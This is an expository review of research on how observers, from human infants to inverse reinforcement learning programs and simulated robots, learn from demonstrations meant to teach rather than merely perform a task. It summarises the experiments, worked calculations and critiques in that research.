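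Ho and colleagues offer two reasons why the instruction might have stopped mattering. The observer had only two possibilities to consider instead of eight, and the difference between showing and doing may have left little room for interpretation to matter. The first reason is plausible. If someone crosses orange and purple several times and never touches cyan, a pragmatic observer can infer that cyan is dangerous, while a literal observer may have no firm view. When the only choice is between a strong and a weak jumper, there are fewer chances for one observer to reach a conclusion that the other misses. Still, a pragmatic observer should have been more confident, and the observers who received the instruction weren't.

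The second reason is weaker because showing more than doubled the odds of a correct answer, so observers of ordinary play had plenty of room to improve. Sixteen rounds with one demonstrator may instead have given observers enough time to work out her purpose for themselves. It's also possible that the two experiments agree, since the interval for the instruction's effect on jumper judgments runs from about 0.8 to 1.2, which includes the 1.14 from the colored tiles.

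### Natural pedagogy

Children notice when an adult looks at them, calls their name or speaks in the sing-song tone that people use with babies. Psychologists call these ostensive signals because they show that a message is meant for the listener. In 2009, Csibra and Gergely used the name "natural pedagogy" for their theory that human infants are adapted to learn from such messages.

According to the theory, ostensive signals lead an infant to expect new and relevant information, and to treat it as general knowledge. Hernik and Csibra (2015), in *Infants learn enduring functions of novel tools from action demonstrations*, call the second tendency a "genericity bias". An infant who merely sees a man open a bottle with a spoon may think he just happened to do it that once. If the man first catches the infant's eye, the infant should conclude that spoons of this kind are for opening bottles.

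The pragmatic observer in Ho and colleagues' models needs no special adaptation to draw stronger conclusions from a lesson. Ho and colleagues suggest that natural pedagogy may describe a sensible starting assumption for this observer. Adults know many generally useful things that infants don't, so an adult's lesson to an infant is probably about one of those things. Adults might start with a different assumption about each other. For example, a man who draws attention to his expensive car is more likely to be telling people about his income than about cars.

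### Lighting a lamp with one's head

Much of the debate about natural pedagogy concerns an experiment reported in *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds*. Gergely, Bekkering and Király had infants watch an adult bend forward and press a touch-sensitive lamp with her forehead. When her hands were free, 69 percent of the infants later tried it with their own heads. When she was using her hands to hold a blanket around herself, 21 percent did. The original explanation was that infants judge whether an action is rational. If the adult's hands were busy, she had a reason to use her head that didn't apply to the infants.

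Király, Csibra and Gergely, in *Beyond rational imitation*, point out a weakness in this explanation. If infants choose efficient actions, they should use their hands whatever the adult did. Either result would have supported the earlier account, which treated copying the head action as a sign that infants were looking for its hidden reason, and not copying it as a sign that they already understood the reason.

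Their own experiment, published in 2013, also compared demonstrations with and without ostensive signals. The final sample was 69 infants aged 14 months. In the communicative version, the adult sat about a meter away, called the infant's name and made eye contact between her three demonstrations. In the other version, the infant was playing with a parent about two meters away. The adult came in, rang a buzzer to get the infant's attention and performed the same actions without looking at the infant. A hidden light showed her when the infant was watching. Ten minutes later, the infants had 20 seconds to touch the lamp with their heads or bring them within 10 centimeters of it.

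When the adult communicated, infants copied the head action more often if her hands had been free (p = .018), but whether her hands were free made no detectable difference when she didn't communicate (p = .489). This interaction was significant (p = .012). The paper reports no overall effect of communication, although its test statistic, 4.56 with one degree of freedom, corresponds to a p-value of about .03.

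Every infant tried the lamp by hand first, which always worked. Only about two thirds of those who then used their heads lit it that way. The infants also weren't copying the exact movement. Of the 28 who imitated the action, only three began with the forehead, while ten began with the mouth. Király and colleagues conclude that infants learned a goal, lighting the lamp, and a subgoal, making contact with the head, then found their own way of achieving both.

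A second experiment with 45 infants tested whether they used their heads to please the adult. A week after a communicative demonstration, infants whose demonstrator was in the room did not copy the head action significantly more often than infants who were alone with a parent (p = .462). With only about 15 infants in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. A third group saw the adult stop about 2 centimeters short of the lamp, which stayed dark. These infants copied her much less, so ostensive signals alone weren't enough. The demonstration lacked both the touch and the light, so it's hard to say which omission reduced the copying.

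### How a pragmatic observer would treat the lamp

A calculation can illustrate Ho and colleagues' explanation, using the same settings as the four-cell grid (a temperature of 1 and a κ of 10). Suppose an infant initially thinks there is a 0.10 probability that using the head is the right way to light the lamp. He expects someone with free hands who just wants light to use her head with probability 0.80 if it is the right way and 0.20 if it isn't.

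| What the infant sees | Literal observer's belief in using the head | Pragmatic observer's belief |
|---|---|---|
| She uses her head with her hands free | 0.31 | 0.88 |
| She uses her head with her hands occupied | 0.10 | 0.10 |

When a teacher uses her head although her hands are free, a literal observer suspects a mistake or a whim, while a pragmatic observer reasons that she probably would not have done so unless she wanted him to learn something from it. If her hands are occupied, she has to use her head whether or not she is teaching, so neither observer learns anything from the choice.

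The model that Ho and colleagues used also allows for an adult who has no interest in the lamp, so the hands-occupied demonstration teaches that the lamp is worth lighting. A pragmatic observer learns this more firmly and then lights the lamp the usual way, by hand. The model therefore predicts that communication makes infants copy the head action more often when the adult's hands are free and less often when they are occupied. Ho and colleagues report that the infants' results followed this pattern.

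### A block that turns out to be magnetic

In 2012, Lucas Butler and Ellen Markman tested whether preschoolers learn more about an object's hidden properties when an adult addresses them. As Ho and colleagues describe Butler and Markman's third experiment, with 3- and 4-year-olds, an experimenter was tidying a table that held paperclips and a wooden block he had earlier called a "blicket". As he tidied, the block landed on the paperclips and they stuck to it.

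Each child saw one of three versions. In the accidental version, the experimenter seemed to drop the block and said "Oops!" In the intentional version, he placed it on the clips deliberately but ignored the child. In the communicative version, he said "Look, watch this" before placing it. The children then received blickets and paperclips to play with, but none of these blickets was magnetic.

The 4-year-olds in the communicative group played with the blocks longer and made more attempts to pick up clips than those in the accidental and intentional groups, which did not differ detectably from each other. The 3-year-olds did not show this pattern.

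As in the earlier example of tidying a table, a pragmatic observer concludes from the communicative version that the experimenter wanted him to see the clips stick. Ho and colleagues' model also explains why the other two groups behaved alike. A literal observer sees a slip of the hand in the accidental version and an error of judgment in the intentional one, but the clips provide the same evidence in both.

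Whether an action was accidental matters more when the action itself is the lesson. The review *What Does It Take for an Infant to Learn How to Use a Tool by Observation?* reports that young children are less likely to copy a successful method if the adult says "Whoops" than if she says "There". An accidental action is poor evidence of how to do something, but it can still show what an object does, such as when someone drops a magnet and it attracts paperclips.

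### Tools that peel and heal bananas

Hernik and Csibra studied what infants learn about the purpose of a tool. They tested 16 infants, aged about 13 and a half months, in each of their first three experiments. The infants watched videos in which a pair of hands placed an upside-down flower pot over a banana, twisted the pot and lifted it off. One pot appeared to peel the banana, and the other appeared to "heal" it, turning a peeled banana back into an unpeeled one. The pots differed in color and material, but the hands used both in the same way, so the infants couldn't tell from the movement what either pot was for.

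After eight such videos, the infants saw silent ones that began with the banana already covered. In half of these, the pot produced the wrong result. Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect. In the first experiment, the infants heard a familiar woman's voice speaking to them during the initial videos, and 12 of the 16 later looked longer at the wrong results (p = .018).

The second experiment kept the friendly voice, but the banana came out of the pot unchanged. Each pot appeared with the same final state as before, so an infant who had only learned which pot went with which banana should have responded as in the first experiment. Only 6 of the 16 infants looked longer at the mismatched results. Hernik and Csibra conclude that infants connect a tool with a result when they can see the result as the purpose of using the tool.

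In the third experiment, the pots worked again, but an unfamiliar voice spoke in a flat tone to "ladies and gentlemen". Infants looked longer at the wrong result in the first pair of test videos (p = .034), so they had learned what the pots did even though no one had addressed them. In the second pair, the effect was gone, and they tended to look longer at the correct result (p = .052), whereas in the first experiment the expectation had lasted into the second pair. Hernik and Csibra infer that infants who had seen a communicative demonstration held on to what they had learned after one contrary example. The difference between the first and third experiments just reached significance (p = .042), but a fourth experiment repeated the main pattern.

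Ho and colleagues model the infants' looking time with surprisal, −log(p), where p is the probability the observer gave to what he then saw. Suppose a pragmatic observer expects a peeled banana with probability 0.9. His surprisal, using natural logarithms, is 2.3 for an unpeeled banana and 0.1 for a peeled one. For a literal observer who expects a peeled banana with probability 0.6, the figures are 0.9 and 0.5, so he is less surprised by an unpeeled banana and would more easily give up his belief.

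### Explanations written after the results

Ho and colleagues built all three models after the children's results were known. They chose what each observer considers possible, what the observer believes at first, and which version of the experiment calls for a pragmatic observer. They then checked that the models reproduced the overall pattern. The models' results for the lamp and the block held across a range of parameter settings, but nobody went on to test new predictions from the models with other children.

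The details don't always fit. The banana model considers a single trial and predicts that infants who weren't addressed will be less surprised from the start, but Hernik and Csibra found this difference only in the second pair of test videos. The model also implies that when a tool does nothing, infants will be slightly more surprised by the familiar outcome, because they wonder why the demonstrator keeps trying. Ten of 16 infants did look longer at it, but a split that uneven would often occur by chance. For the block, the model doesn't explain why 4-year-olds behaved like pragmatic observers and 3-year-olds didn't, when 14-month-olds apparently did with the lamp.

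### Communication or attention

Critics of natural pedagogy favor simpler explanations of these effects. In *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) attribute the original head-touch result to distraction, arguing that infants copy the head action less when something else in the scene competes for their attention. When the researchers changed how conspicuous the surroundings were in the two original conditions, the results were the exact opposite of what rational imitation predicts. They therefore reject the claim that a grasp of rational action plays a key role in selective imitation at this age. Their result poses the same problem for the pragmatic-observer model, which makes the same prediction about free and occupied hands.

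In 2011, Markus Paulus and colleagues argued instead that seeing an action automatically activates the infant's own movements, and that infants copy the action if they are physically able to. Király and colleagues reply that the infants in their study saw the same head movement whether or not the adult communicated, but copied selectively only when she did. Infants who began with the mouth or a cheek also weren't reproducing her movement closely.

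Király and colleagues argue against the distraction account by noting that infants who copied the head action had watched the demonstration for 34.4 seconds on average, and those who didn't had watched for 34.1. This rules out a large difference in total looking time, but infants could have spent most of that time looking at the blanket. The researchers also didn't vary how conspicuous the blanket was, so their data can't explain Beisert and colleagues' reversal. The two versions of Király and colleagues' demonstration differed in more than communication. Infants who weren't addressed also sat farther away, had a parent to play with and didn't have the demonstrator with them at the test. The second experiment dealt only with the demonstrator's absence.

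Hernik and Csibra controlled attention more closely, since every infant sat in front of the same screen. Infants watched 97 percent of the videos with the friendly voice and 98 percent of those with the flat one. But the researchers replaced seven infants in the third experiment for fussing, looking away too soon or staring at the screen throughout, compared with two in the first. The flat voice may have held infants' interest less well, and if so, the final sample included only those who tolerated it.

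The two kinds of explanation can both be true. *The development of social learning*, a review, describes evidence that ostensive signals prompt infants to pay attention and help them divide a sequence into separate actions. In one study, 18-month-olds imitated a sequence better when such signals marked where its parts began and ended. A signal could do this without the infant thinking that someone was teaching him. To separate the explanations, an experiment needs a case in which they predict different behavior. If communication only made infants more attentive, it should increase copying of the head action whether the adult's hands are free or occupied. Ho and colleagues summarize the lamp results as showing that communication reduces copying when the hands are occupied, but Király and colleagues' significance tests compare free and occupied hands and don't test that reduction directly.

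### The cost of assuming a complete lesson

An observer who trusts a teacher also learns from what she leaves out. In *The double-edged sword of pedagogy* (2011), Elizabeth Bonawitz and colleagues gave preschoolers a toy with several hidden functions. In one group, an adult presented herself as a teacher and demonstrated one function, which made the toy squeak. In a second group, she gave the same demonstration but had to leave immediately afterward. A third group saw an adult who didn't know the toy make it squeak by accident, and a fourth saw no demonstration. Children in the first group played almost entirely with the squeaker. The others explored the toy more widely and were more likely to find its other functions.

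A pragmatic observer would behave this way. Suppose a child thinks there is a 0.50 chance that a toy has a second function. A teacher who knew about a second function would stop after showing the first with a probability of only 0.20, but would always stop there if the toy had no other function. When she stops, the child's belief in a second function drops to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.50), or about 0.17, and looking for it seems hardly worth the effort. If she stops because someone calls her away, the belief stays at 0.50, because the interruption would have stopped her whether or not there was a second function.

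The interrupted lesson is valuable evidence in the dispute about attention because the adult drew the child's attention to the squeaker in the same way in both lessons, but only the complete one narrowed the child's play. In a second experiment, children also explored less after overhearing an adult teach another child, but not after overhearing her teach an adult. Bonawitz and colleagues explain that another child probably knows about as much as the listener, so a lesson that is complete for one should be complete for the other. An adult may already know about the toy's other functions, so the teacher has no need to mention them.

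This is consistent with the magnetic block experiment, where communication led children to explore more, because those children were trying to produce the effect they had been shown, even though their blocks didn't work. In both cases, teaching strengthened the child's belief in the demonstrated function. This made other functions seem less likely when the toy worked, and made the child slower to give up when it didn't.

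Children can also learn steps that serve no purpose, which psychologists call overimitation. Király and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Ben Kenward in which preschoolers copied actions they had already found to be unnecessary, apparently because they thought this was the proper way to do things. Copying such steps is a mistake if the demonstrator was careless, but sensible if she was teaching a custom, such as eating with cutlery.

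### Recognizing a lesson

These inferences depend on the observer knowing whether to expect teaching. Eye contact or a spoken "watch this" makes the intent to teach clear, but sometimes the observer has only the movement to go on. Amanda Royka and colleagues (2022), in *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, proposed that people recognize a communicative movement by its lack of any other purpose. Someone who reaches toward a cup probably wants the cup. If she moves her hand back and forth in empty air, she isn't reaching for anything, and the repetition makes an accident less likely. Their participants tended to judge movements as communicative when they were repetitive and unlikely to come from someone acting on the world. The result held across several kinds of task and in a community with little involvement in the market economy.

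Showing is harder to recognize by this rule because it usually accomplishes the task as well. The clues are the parts of a demonstration that the task doesn't explain, such as returns to earlier tiles. Ho and colleagues tested whether such clues were enough to identify showing, using an observer model that was initially uncertain whether the demonstrator was trying to inform. The final probability it assigned to informing was on average 0.09 higher for people showing the colored tiles than for people only doing the task. For the jumpers, the difference was 0.17. The trajectories therefore contain some evidence of the demonstrator's purpose, but a single demonstration on the colored tiles provides only a little.

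## Simulations in which algorithms learn from teaching demonstrations

A standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) program is built on the assumption that the demonstrator is only doing the task, so it can't recognize teaching as a human observer might. In 2016, Ho and colleagues gave the colored-tile demonstrations to a program of this kind to test whether showing would still help it learn.

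### A learner that doesn't expect teaching

They used an algorithm called Maximum Likelihood IRL (MLIRL). Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, describe it as a simple method that they had not seen set out before. Bayesian IRL keeps a probability for every possible reward function, but MLIRL looks for the single set of feature weights w that makes the observed actions most probable:

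maximize L(w) = Σ log P(a | s, w)

The sum runs over every state and action in the demonstrations, and P is a Boltzmann policy. The algorithm starts with random weights and calculates the probability of each observed action under those weights. It then changes each weight slightly in whichever direction increases L, and repeats this many times.

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues illustrate the method with a five-by-five grid that contains puddles. An expert takes one of the many shortest paths to the goal and stays dry. She may have missed the puddles by chance, but her path is more probable if puddles are worth less than dry ground, so MLIRL infers that she avoided them on purpose.

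Such coincidences explain how showing can help a learner that doesn't expect it. In the four-cell grid, suppose white is known to be worth 0 and the temperature is 1. If w is the weight for orange, the probability of crossing orange is 1/(1 + e^(−w)). When the demonstrator takes the white route, L increases as w falls. The white route has a probability of 0.50 if w is 0, 0.88 if w is −2 and 0.99 if w is −5, so the algorithm keeps lowering its estimate of w until it runs out of steps. When orange is safe, a person who is only doing the task takes the white route half the time, and each time the learner ends up with a very low weight for orange. A person who is showing the task prevents this error by crossing orange.

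Ho and colleagues did not allow any weight except the goal's to rise above zero, and this limit affects what the learner infers from that crossing. Without it, crossing orange would push w upward forever, because the crossing becomes more probable as orange becomes more valuable. With the limit, the estimate stops at 0, which is the true value of a safe tile.

The constraint matters even more when demonstrators loop, because a learner that could assign positive weights might infer from the loops that colored tiles earn points. With a discount factor of 0.95, entering a tile worth r points at every step forever has a total discounted value of r/(1 − 0.95) = 20r. If r is more than half a point, this exceeds the 10 points for the goal, and a learner that planned with such weights would circle the tiles and never finish.

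Ho and colleagues trained MLIRL on people's demonstrations and on the two highest-ranked trajectories from each of their models. They measured the average distance between the learned weights and the true ones. Overall, this distance was smaller after showing than after doing, for both people and models. The paper doesn't report a significance test for this comparison.

Distance between weights is also an imperfect measure of what a learner can do. In the earlier example with a two-move route across orange and a four-move detour, the detour is better if orange's true loss is 2 points. A learner that estimates a loss of 6 is off by 4 points but still takes the detour, while one that estimates a loss of 1 is off by only 1 point but takes the worse route. The result shows that a program can benefit from teaching it doesn't expect, but not how much reward it would gain on a new grid.

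Other versions of the algorithm may respond differently to a demonstration. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) multiplies each term in the sum by γ^t, where γ is the discount factor and t is the number of steps since the start. With a discount factor of 0.95, an action 20 steps into the demonstration counts for 36 percent as much as the first. This learner would therefore learn less from a demonstrator who makes an informative detour near the end than from one who makes it at the start.

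### A learner that looks for a lesson

Brown and Niekum went further and built a learner that expects teaching, which they call Bayesian Information-Optimal IRL (BIO-IRL). It searches for a reward function that makes the demonstrations look both optimal and informative:

P(D | R) ∝ exp(−c · gap(D, R)) × Π P(a | s, R)

The product is the usual likelihood from Bayesian IRL. The first factor reduces the probability of any reward function for which D would have been a poor lesson. The number c sets how confident the learner is that someone chose the demonstrations to teach it. Brown and Niekum write c as λ, but it isn't a temperature. When c is zero, BIO-IRL is the same as Bayesian IRL.

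To calculate the gap for a candidate reward function, the learner takes the teacher's role and runs the SCOT algorithm to find the best lesson for that reward function, keeping only as many demonstrations as it actually received. It then compares how well the two sets of demonstrations determine the boundaries of the behavioral equivalence class. Each boundary has a direction, and two directions x and y of length 1 have a similarity of 1 − arccos(x · y)/π, which is 1 if they coincide and 0.5 if they are at right angles. The gap is the difference between the average similarity for the SCOT lesson and for the real one.

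In the six-cell grid, for example, suppose the learner sees one demonstration, from the bottom middle, and considers whether grey is bad enough to justify the long detour. The class for a reward function that makes grey this bad has two boundaries, w0 ≤ 0 and w1 ≤ 3w0. The demonstration conveys the first exactly, but instead of the second it conveys w1 ≤ w0, whose boundary is about 27 degrees away, for a similarity of 0.85. Averaged over both boundaries, the similarity is 0.93. A demonstration from the top right would have scored 1, so the gap is 0.07.

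If c is 10, this gap roughly halves the likelihood of a severe penalty for grey. If c is 100, the value Brown and Niekum used in their main test, it cuts the likelihood to less than a thousandth. The likelihood falls because a teacher who wanted to warn the learner about grey would have started at the top right. If the demonstrator started at the bottom middle only because they happened to be standing there, this inference would badly mislead the learner.

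Brown and Niekum give the example of a row of cells with three features (orange, white and black). One demonstration fits several policies, and Bayesian IRL gives a likelihood of 1 to every reward function that leads to any of them. BIO-IRL favors the policy under which orange and black are equally good and both better than white. If black had been better than the other two, an informative teacher would have started at the far left and walked to the far right.

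Brown and Niekum then compared the two learners on a simulated ball-sorting task. A ball starts somewhere on a table and has to go into one of four bins at the corners. The reward depends on five features, one for each bin and one for the table. They drew 50 random reward functions, used SCOT to choose demonstrations for each, and gave both learners the demonstrations one at a time. BIO-IRL needed fewer demonstrations to learn a good policy.

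This was the most favorable test possible for BIO-IRL, because SCOT chose the demonstrations and BIO-IRL also uses SCOT to predict what a teacher would show. A human teacher would choose different demonstrations, so BIO-IRL would compute a gap even for the correct reward function. This would happen even if she taught better than SCOT, because the gap is an absolute difference and counts equally against a reward function whether the demonstrations are better or worse than expected. Brown and Niekum did not test BIO-IRL on demonstrations that nobody had chosen to be informative.

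### Robots that stack blocks

Both of these learners work on small grids and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) tests teaching with neural networks that control a simulated robot arm.

The arm moves three colored blocks, and each of its 35 goals is an arrangement such as a stack or a pyramid. One movement can achieve several goals. Suppose the green and red blocks are close together, the blue one is farther away, and the teacher wants blue next to green. If she moves blue to the other two, she might have wanted it next to red. She can make her goal clear by moving green to blue instead, away from red.

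Caselles-Dupré and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two teachers to reach every goal. After each success, the teacher that learned to show also used Bayes' rule and its own policy to infer a goal from the trajectory it had just produced, and earned an extra point if the inference was correct. This encouraged it to reach each goal in a way that it would not have used for any other.

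The training worked. The showing teacher identified its own goals from its trajectories 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 83.4 percent for the teacher that was only doing the task. In 500 situations that the researchers picked because two goals were easy to confuse, the showing teacher produced ambiguous demonstrations 9 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the other teacher.

In the second phase, a learner watched each demonstration and used its own policy to infer the goal. The teacher then told the learner whether it was right. The learner stored and trained on the demonstrations whose goals it had inferred correctly and discarded the rest. In either case, it then tried to reach the goal it had inferred and learned from the attempt.

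There were also two learners. One was literal. The other, like the showing teacher, was tested on whether it could infer its own goal from its own trajectory, and it earned an extra point when it could. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues call this learner "pragmatic", but unlike the pragmatic observers in Ho and colleagues' models, it does not model whether the teacher is trying to inform it. It is labelled "self-testing" in the table, which gives the percentage of goals that each learner could infer from new demonstrations and the percentage it could reach, after 100 or 1,000 demonstrations per goal.

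| Teacher | Learner | Inferred (100) | Reached (100) | Inferred (1,000) | Reached (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing | Literal | 30.9 | 50.2 | 75.3 | 93.3 |
| Showing | Literal | 49.6 | 62.7 | 80.0 | 94.5 |
| Doing | Self-testing | 61.3 | 84.8 | 76.0 | 96.6 |
| Showing | Self-testing | 69.2 | 89.4 | 84.7 | 97.1 |

With 100 demonstrations per goal, showing helped both learners, but self-testing helped more. A literal learner reached 62.7 percent of the goals with a showing teacher, while a self-testing learner reached 84.8 percent with a teacher that only did the task. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues multiply the two percentages to get one score, which rises from 0.15 for the worst pair to 0.62 for the best, mostly because of the change in learner.

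Ambiguity reduces the data available in this setup because a learner can't use a demonstration whose goal it misreads. At the accuracies in the table, the literal learner with the doing teacher would keep about 31 of every 100 demonstrations, and the best pair would keep about 69. With 1,000 demonstrations per goal, even the worst pair has plenty to learn from, and showing raises the share of goals reached by at most about one percentage point. Even 100 demonstrations per goal is a lot by human standards, since the total for 35 goals is 3,500.

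The showing teacher can identify its own goals from its demonstrations 95.6 percent of the time, but no learner managed more than 84.7 percent. The teacher checks each demonstration against its own policy, while the learner interprets it with a different one. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues acknowledge that neither has a model of the other.

Showing also helped a neural network that had no model of planning. In a separate test, the researchers trained the network to predict the goal directly from a demonstration, using the correct goals as labels. With 1,000 demonstrations per goal, it was right 82.0 percent of the time after training on showing and 68.2 percent after training on doing. A demonstration that fits only one goal is easier to label, whatever method the learner uses.

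### When the learner is wrong about the demonstrator

BIO-IRL benefits from teaching because it makes strong inferences about why the demonstrator acted as she did. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask what happens when those inferences are wrong. A person may be doing the task or showing it, and a robot may interpret her literally or pragmatically. Milli and Dragan use "pedagogic" for both the person who shows the task and the robot that expects her to. In two of the four combinations, the robot's interpretation doesn't match what the person is doing, and they prove that one particular mismatch is never better than the other.

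Let U(person, robot) be a payoff that the two share, such as the robot's later reward or the accuracy of its inference. Then

U(showing, pragmatic) ≥ U(showing, literal) ≥ U(doing, literal) ≥ U(doing, pragmatic)

The proof takes three steps, one for each inequality. The first inequality holds because the pragmatic robot is the best response to a person who is showing, so no other robot can do better with her. The second holds because the person who shows is trying to help a literal robot, so she does at least as well with it as someone who is only doing the task. The third holds because the literal robot is the best response to a person who is only doing the task. The person's teaching can be imperfect, as long as she does no worse with the literal robot than if she weren't teaching.

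The table quantifies this for the four-cell grid, again with a temperature of 1 and a κ of 10, and with orange equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Each robot's score is its average surprisal, −log p, where p is the probability it gives to the truth, so lower is better. A robot that ignored the demonstration would score 0.69 and guess correctly half the time.

| Person | Robot | Average surprisal | Correct guesses |
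|---|---|---|---|
| Showing | Pragmatic | 0.04 | 99% |
| Showing | Literal | 0.34 | 99% |
| Doing | Literal | 0.60 | 69% |
| Doing | Pragmatic | 1.51 | 69% |

When the pragmatic robot watches someone who is only doing the task, it scores worse on surprisal than if it had ignored her, because it is nearly certain of the wrong answer in almost a third of cases. The mismatch doesn't change the number of correct guesses here, since both robots give the same yes-or-no answers.

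If the payoff is the average probability that the robot assigns to the truth, the pragmatic robot beats the literal one even when the person is only doing the task, as in the earlier comparison of observers. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the proof assumes that the robot makes the best response to the payoff. Average probability rewards exaggerated confidence, so a robot that reports its actual beliefs isn't making the best response.

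The ranking also compares pairs with different people in them. A literal robot does better with a person who shows than a pragmatic robot does with a person who doesn't, but part of that advantage comes from the better demonstrations. A designer has to choose a robot without knowing which kind of person it will learn from. In the grid, the pragmatic robot gains 0.30 over the literal one with a person who shows and loses 0.90 with one who doesn't, so it is the better choice only if more than about 75 percent of people show. Another task might reverse this. Payoffs of 10, 4, 3 and 2 also satisfy the theorem, and with those the pragmatic robot would be the better choice if more than one person in seven showed.

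### The same test with real people

Because the theorem leaves this question open, the evidence from real demonstrations matters more. Milli and Dragan gave both robots the colored-tile demonstrations, so their study is another analysis of the same 2016 dataset. They took their models and settings from Ho and colleagues' 2018 paper. Each robot guessed the most probable of the eight reward functions and got no credit if it misjudged even one of the three colors.

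As the theorem predicts, a pragmatic robot that watched people who were only doing the task did significantly worse than a literal robot that watched people who were showing it. The pragmatic robot was designed for people who are showing the task, but even with them it did slightly worse than the literal robot. That difference was not statistically significant, so it doesn't establish that the literal robot is better with such people. Still, the pragmatic robot's expected advantage did not appear.

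In simulations where the demonstrators exactly followed the model of showing, the pragmatic robot clearly did better, so the real demonstrators must have departed from that model in some way that hurt the robot's performance. Milli and Dragan suspected that some people who had been asked to show the task were at least partly just doing it. When they fitted both models to each person, the doing model was the better fit for 30 percent of the showing group, while the showing model was the better fit for about 10 percent of the doing group.

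They simulated this mixture in two ways. In one, each simulated person was either doing or showing throughout, with 70 percent showing. In the other, each person followed the showing policy with probability α at every step, and the doing policy otherwise. The best single value of α for the whole group was 0.5, but individuals' values varied widely, and many were near 0 or 1.

The pragmatic robot's accuracy dropped to 90 percent with the first mixture. With the second, it was 97 percent when everyone had an α of 0.5, and 90 percent when each person had her own fitted value. The literal robot's accuracy hardly changed. Even at 90 percent, the pragmatic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one, so the mixture of doing and showing explains only part of the result. Milli and Dragan attribute the rest to unidentified differences between people and the model.

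One possibility is that people leave things out. A pragmatic robot tends to conclude that a color the demonstrator never touches is dangerous, so when a hurried or forgetful teacher skips a safe color, the robot can become confident that it is dangerous. Cakmak and Lopes found that people do give incomplete lessons.

A mixture with an α of only 0.01 or 0.99 also predicted people's actions far better than either pure model. At low temperatures, a pure model gives some actions almost no probability. At a temperature of 0.1, for example, an action worth 1 point less than the best has a probability of about 1 in 22,000. A few such actions can ruin the model's prediction of a person's whole demonstration, but mixing in even a small share of the other policy limits the damage. The same actions could mislead a robot that assumes the pure model is correct.

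### A better prediction can lead to a worse inference

Milli and Dragan tried to improve the pragmatic robot by giving it a more accurate model of people, the step-by-step mixture. The mixture predicted the demonstrations much better, but the robot did no better at inferring the reward function.

They explain how this can happen with an example of nine observations. In terms of the tiles, suppose orange is safe in three demonstrations, where two people cross it and one takes a plain route that avoids it. In the other six, orange is dangerous, and two people take the plain route while four make an obvious detour. One model of people predicts these frequencies exactly. The other is right when orange is safe but reverses the frequencies when it is dangerous, predicting the plain route two thirds of the time and the detour one third.

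The accurate model makes the nine demonstrations four times as probable. But it expects the plain route equally often whether orange is safe or dangerous, so after seeing one, it leaves a robot with a 50 percent belief in each. The inaccurate model leads the robot to believe orange is dangerous with probability 2/3. Only the three plain routes leave any doubt, and the probability of getting all three right is (1/2)³ = 0.125 with the accurate model and (1/3)(2/3)² = 0.148 with the inaccurate one. (Milli and Dragan print the last figure with an extra factor of 2/3, which would reverse the comparison, but the corrected figure supports their claim.)

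The example works because the robot starts out considering both cases equally likely, although the demonstrations include twice as many where orange is dangerous as where it is safe. The second model's error happens to compensate for this wrong starting belief. If the robot started with the right odds, the accurate model would do better, by 0.148 to 0.128. A wrong starting belief can't explain what went wrong with the human data, because every participant demonstrated each of the eight reward functions once and the robot started by considering all eight equally likely.

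A model can still improve its predictions by capturing habits that reveal nothing about the reward. For example, people on a grid tend to turn only once on the way to a goal. A model that includes this habit would predict their routes better, but it wouldn't help a robot tell safe tiles from dangerous ones. Fitting a model directly to infer the reward accurately would avoid this problem, but Milli and Dragan note that this is much harder to compute.

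### Keeping both possibilities open

The pragmatic robot in these tests is certain that the person is teaching, which makes it easy to fault. Ho and colleagues had already described an observer that considers both the possibility that the person is teaching and the possibility that they are just doing the task. They argue that an observer who distinguishes communicative goals from other goals can learn more effectively than one who doesn't.

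In the four-cell grid, a robot that initially assumes the person is as likely to be showing as not has an average surprisal of 0.17 when the person is showing and 0.67 when they aren't. That is half the literal robot's surprisal when the person is showing, and only 0.06 more when they aren't. The uncertain robot gets about half of the benefit of being certain that the person is teaching, and avoids most of the harm. It does better than the literal robot if more than about 27 percent of people teach, while the certain robot does better than the literal one only if more than 75 percent do.

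Milli and Dragan's step-by-step mixture treats every action as a fresh choice between doing and showing, so nothing the person does early on affects how the robot interprets her later. A robot that instead treats teaching as a lasting property of the person can learn over time whether she is teaching. One demonstration provides little evidence of this, as the small differences in Ho and colleagues' estimates showed, but the same person may give dozens. If she walks past several tiles without touching them, and later feedback reveals that they were safe, the robot can stop reading meaning into which tiles she doesn't touch.

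BIO-IRL also has a parameter, c, that sets how strongly the learner expects the demonstrations to be chosen for teaching. Brown and Niekum leave estimating c to future work, and Caselles-Dupré and colleagues do the same with detecting whether a teacher is showing. A robot that is uncertain whether someone is teaching, or one whose expectation of teaching can be adjusted, would still rely on the model of showing when it concludes that someone is teaching. Neither would therefore correct for the unidentified differences between people and the models.

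Ho and colleagues' experiment with human observers offers some support for pragmatic learners. People who were told to expect teaching but saw someone just doing the task did not do measurably worse as a result. They may not have relied heavily on the expectation, or they may have a more accurate idea of how others teach than the one built into the model. Their answers were also easier to get right, because the researchers scored each color separately, while the robots had to name the whole combination.

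Milli and Dragan propose improving the teacher instead. A literal robot is easier to predict, so it may be easier to teach. The theorem gives some reason to expect this to work, because a literal robot never does worse with a person who successfully adapts to it. The gains from Cakmak and Lopes's written advice suggest that people can learn to adapt.

### Learners that only copy

All the learners so far try to work out what the demonstrator wants, but many programs don't. In behavioral cloning, the simplest form of imitation, a program learns which action the demonstrator took in each state and does the same. How well such a program performs depends heavily on whether a lesson is inefficient or only carefully chosen, because the program copies any inefficient actions.

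Teachers often pick the clearest of several equally good ways to do a task. A demonstrator who crosses a safe orange tile earns the same 10 points as one who takes the white route, and moving the green block takes no more effort than moving the blue one if the distances are similar. An algorithm that only copies these demonstrations does the task just as well, but it misses most of the lesson. For example, it can repeat the move across orange without learning that orange is also safe on other grids.

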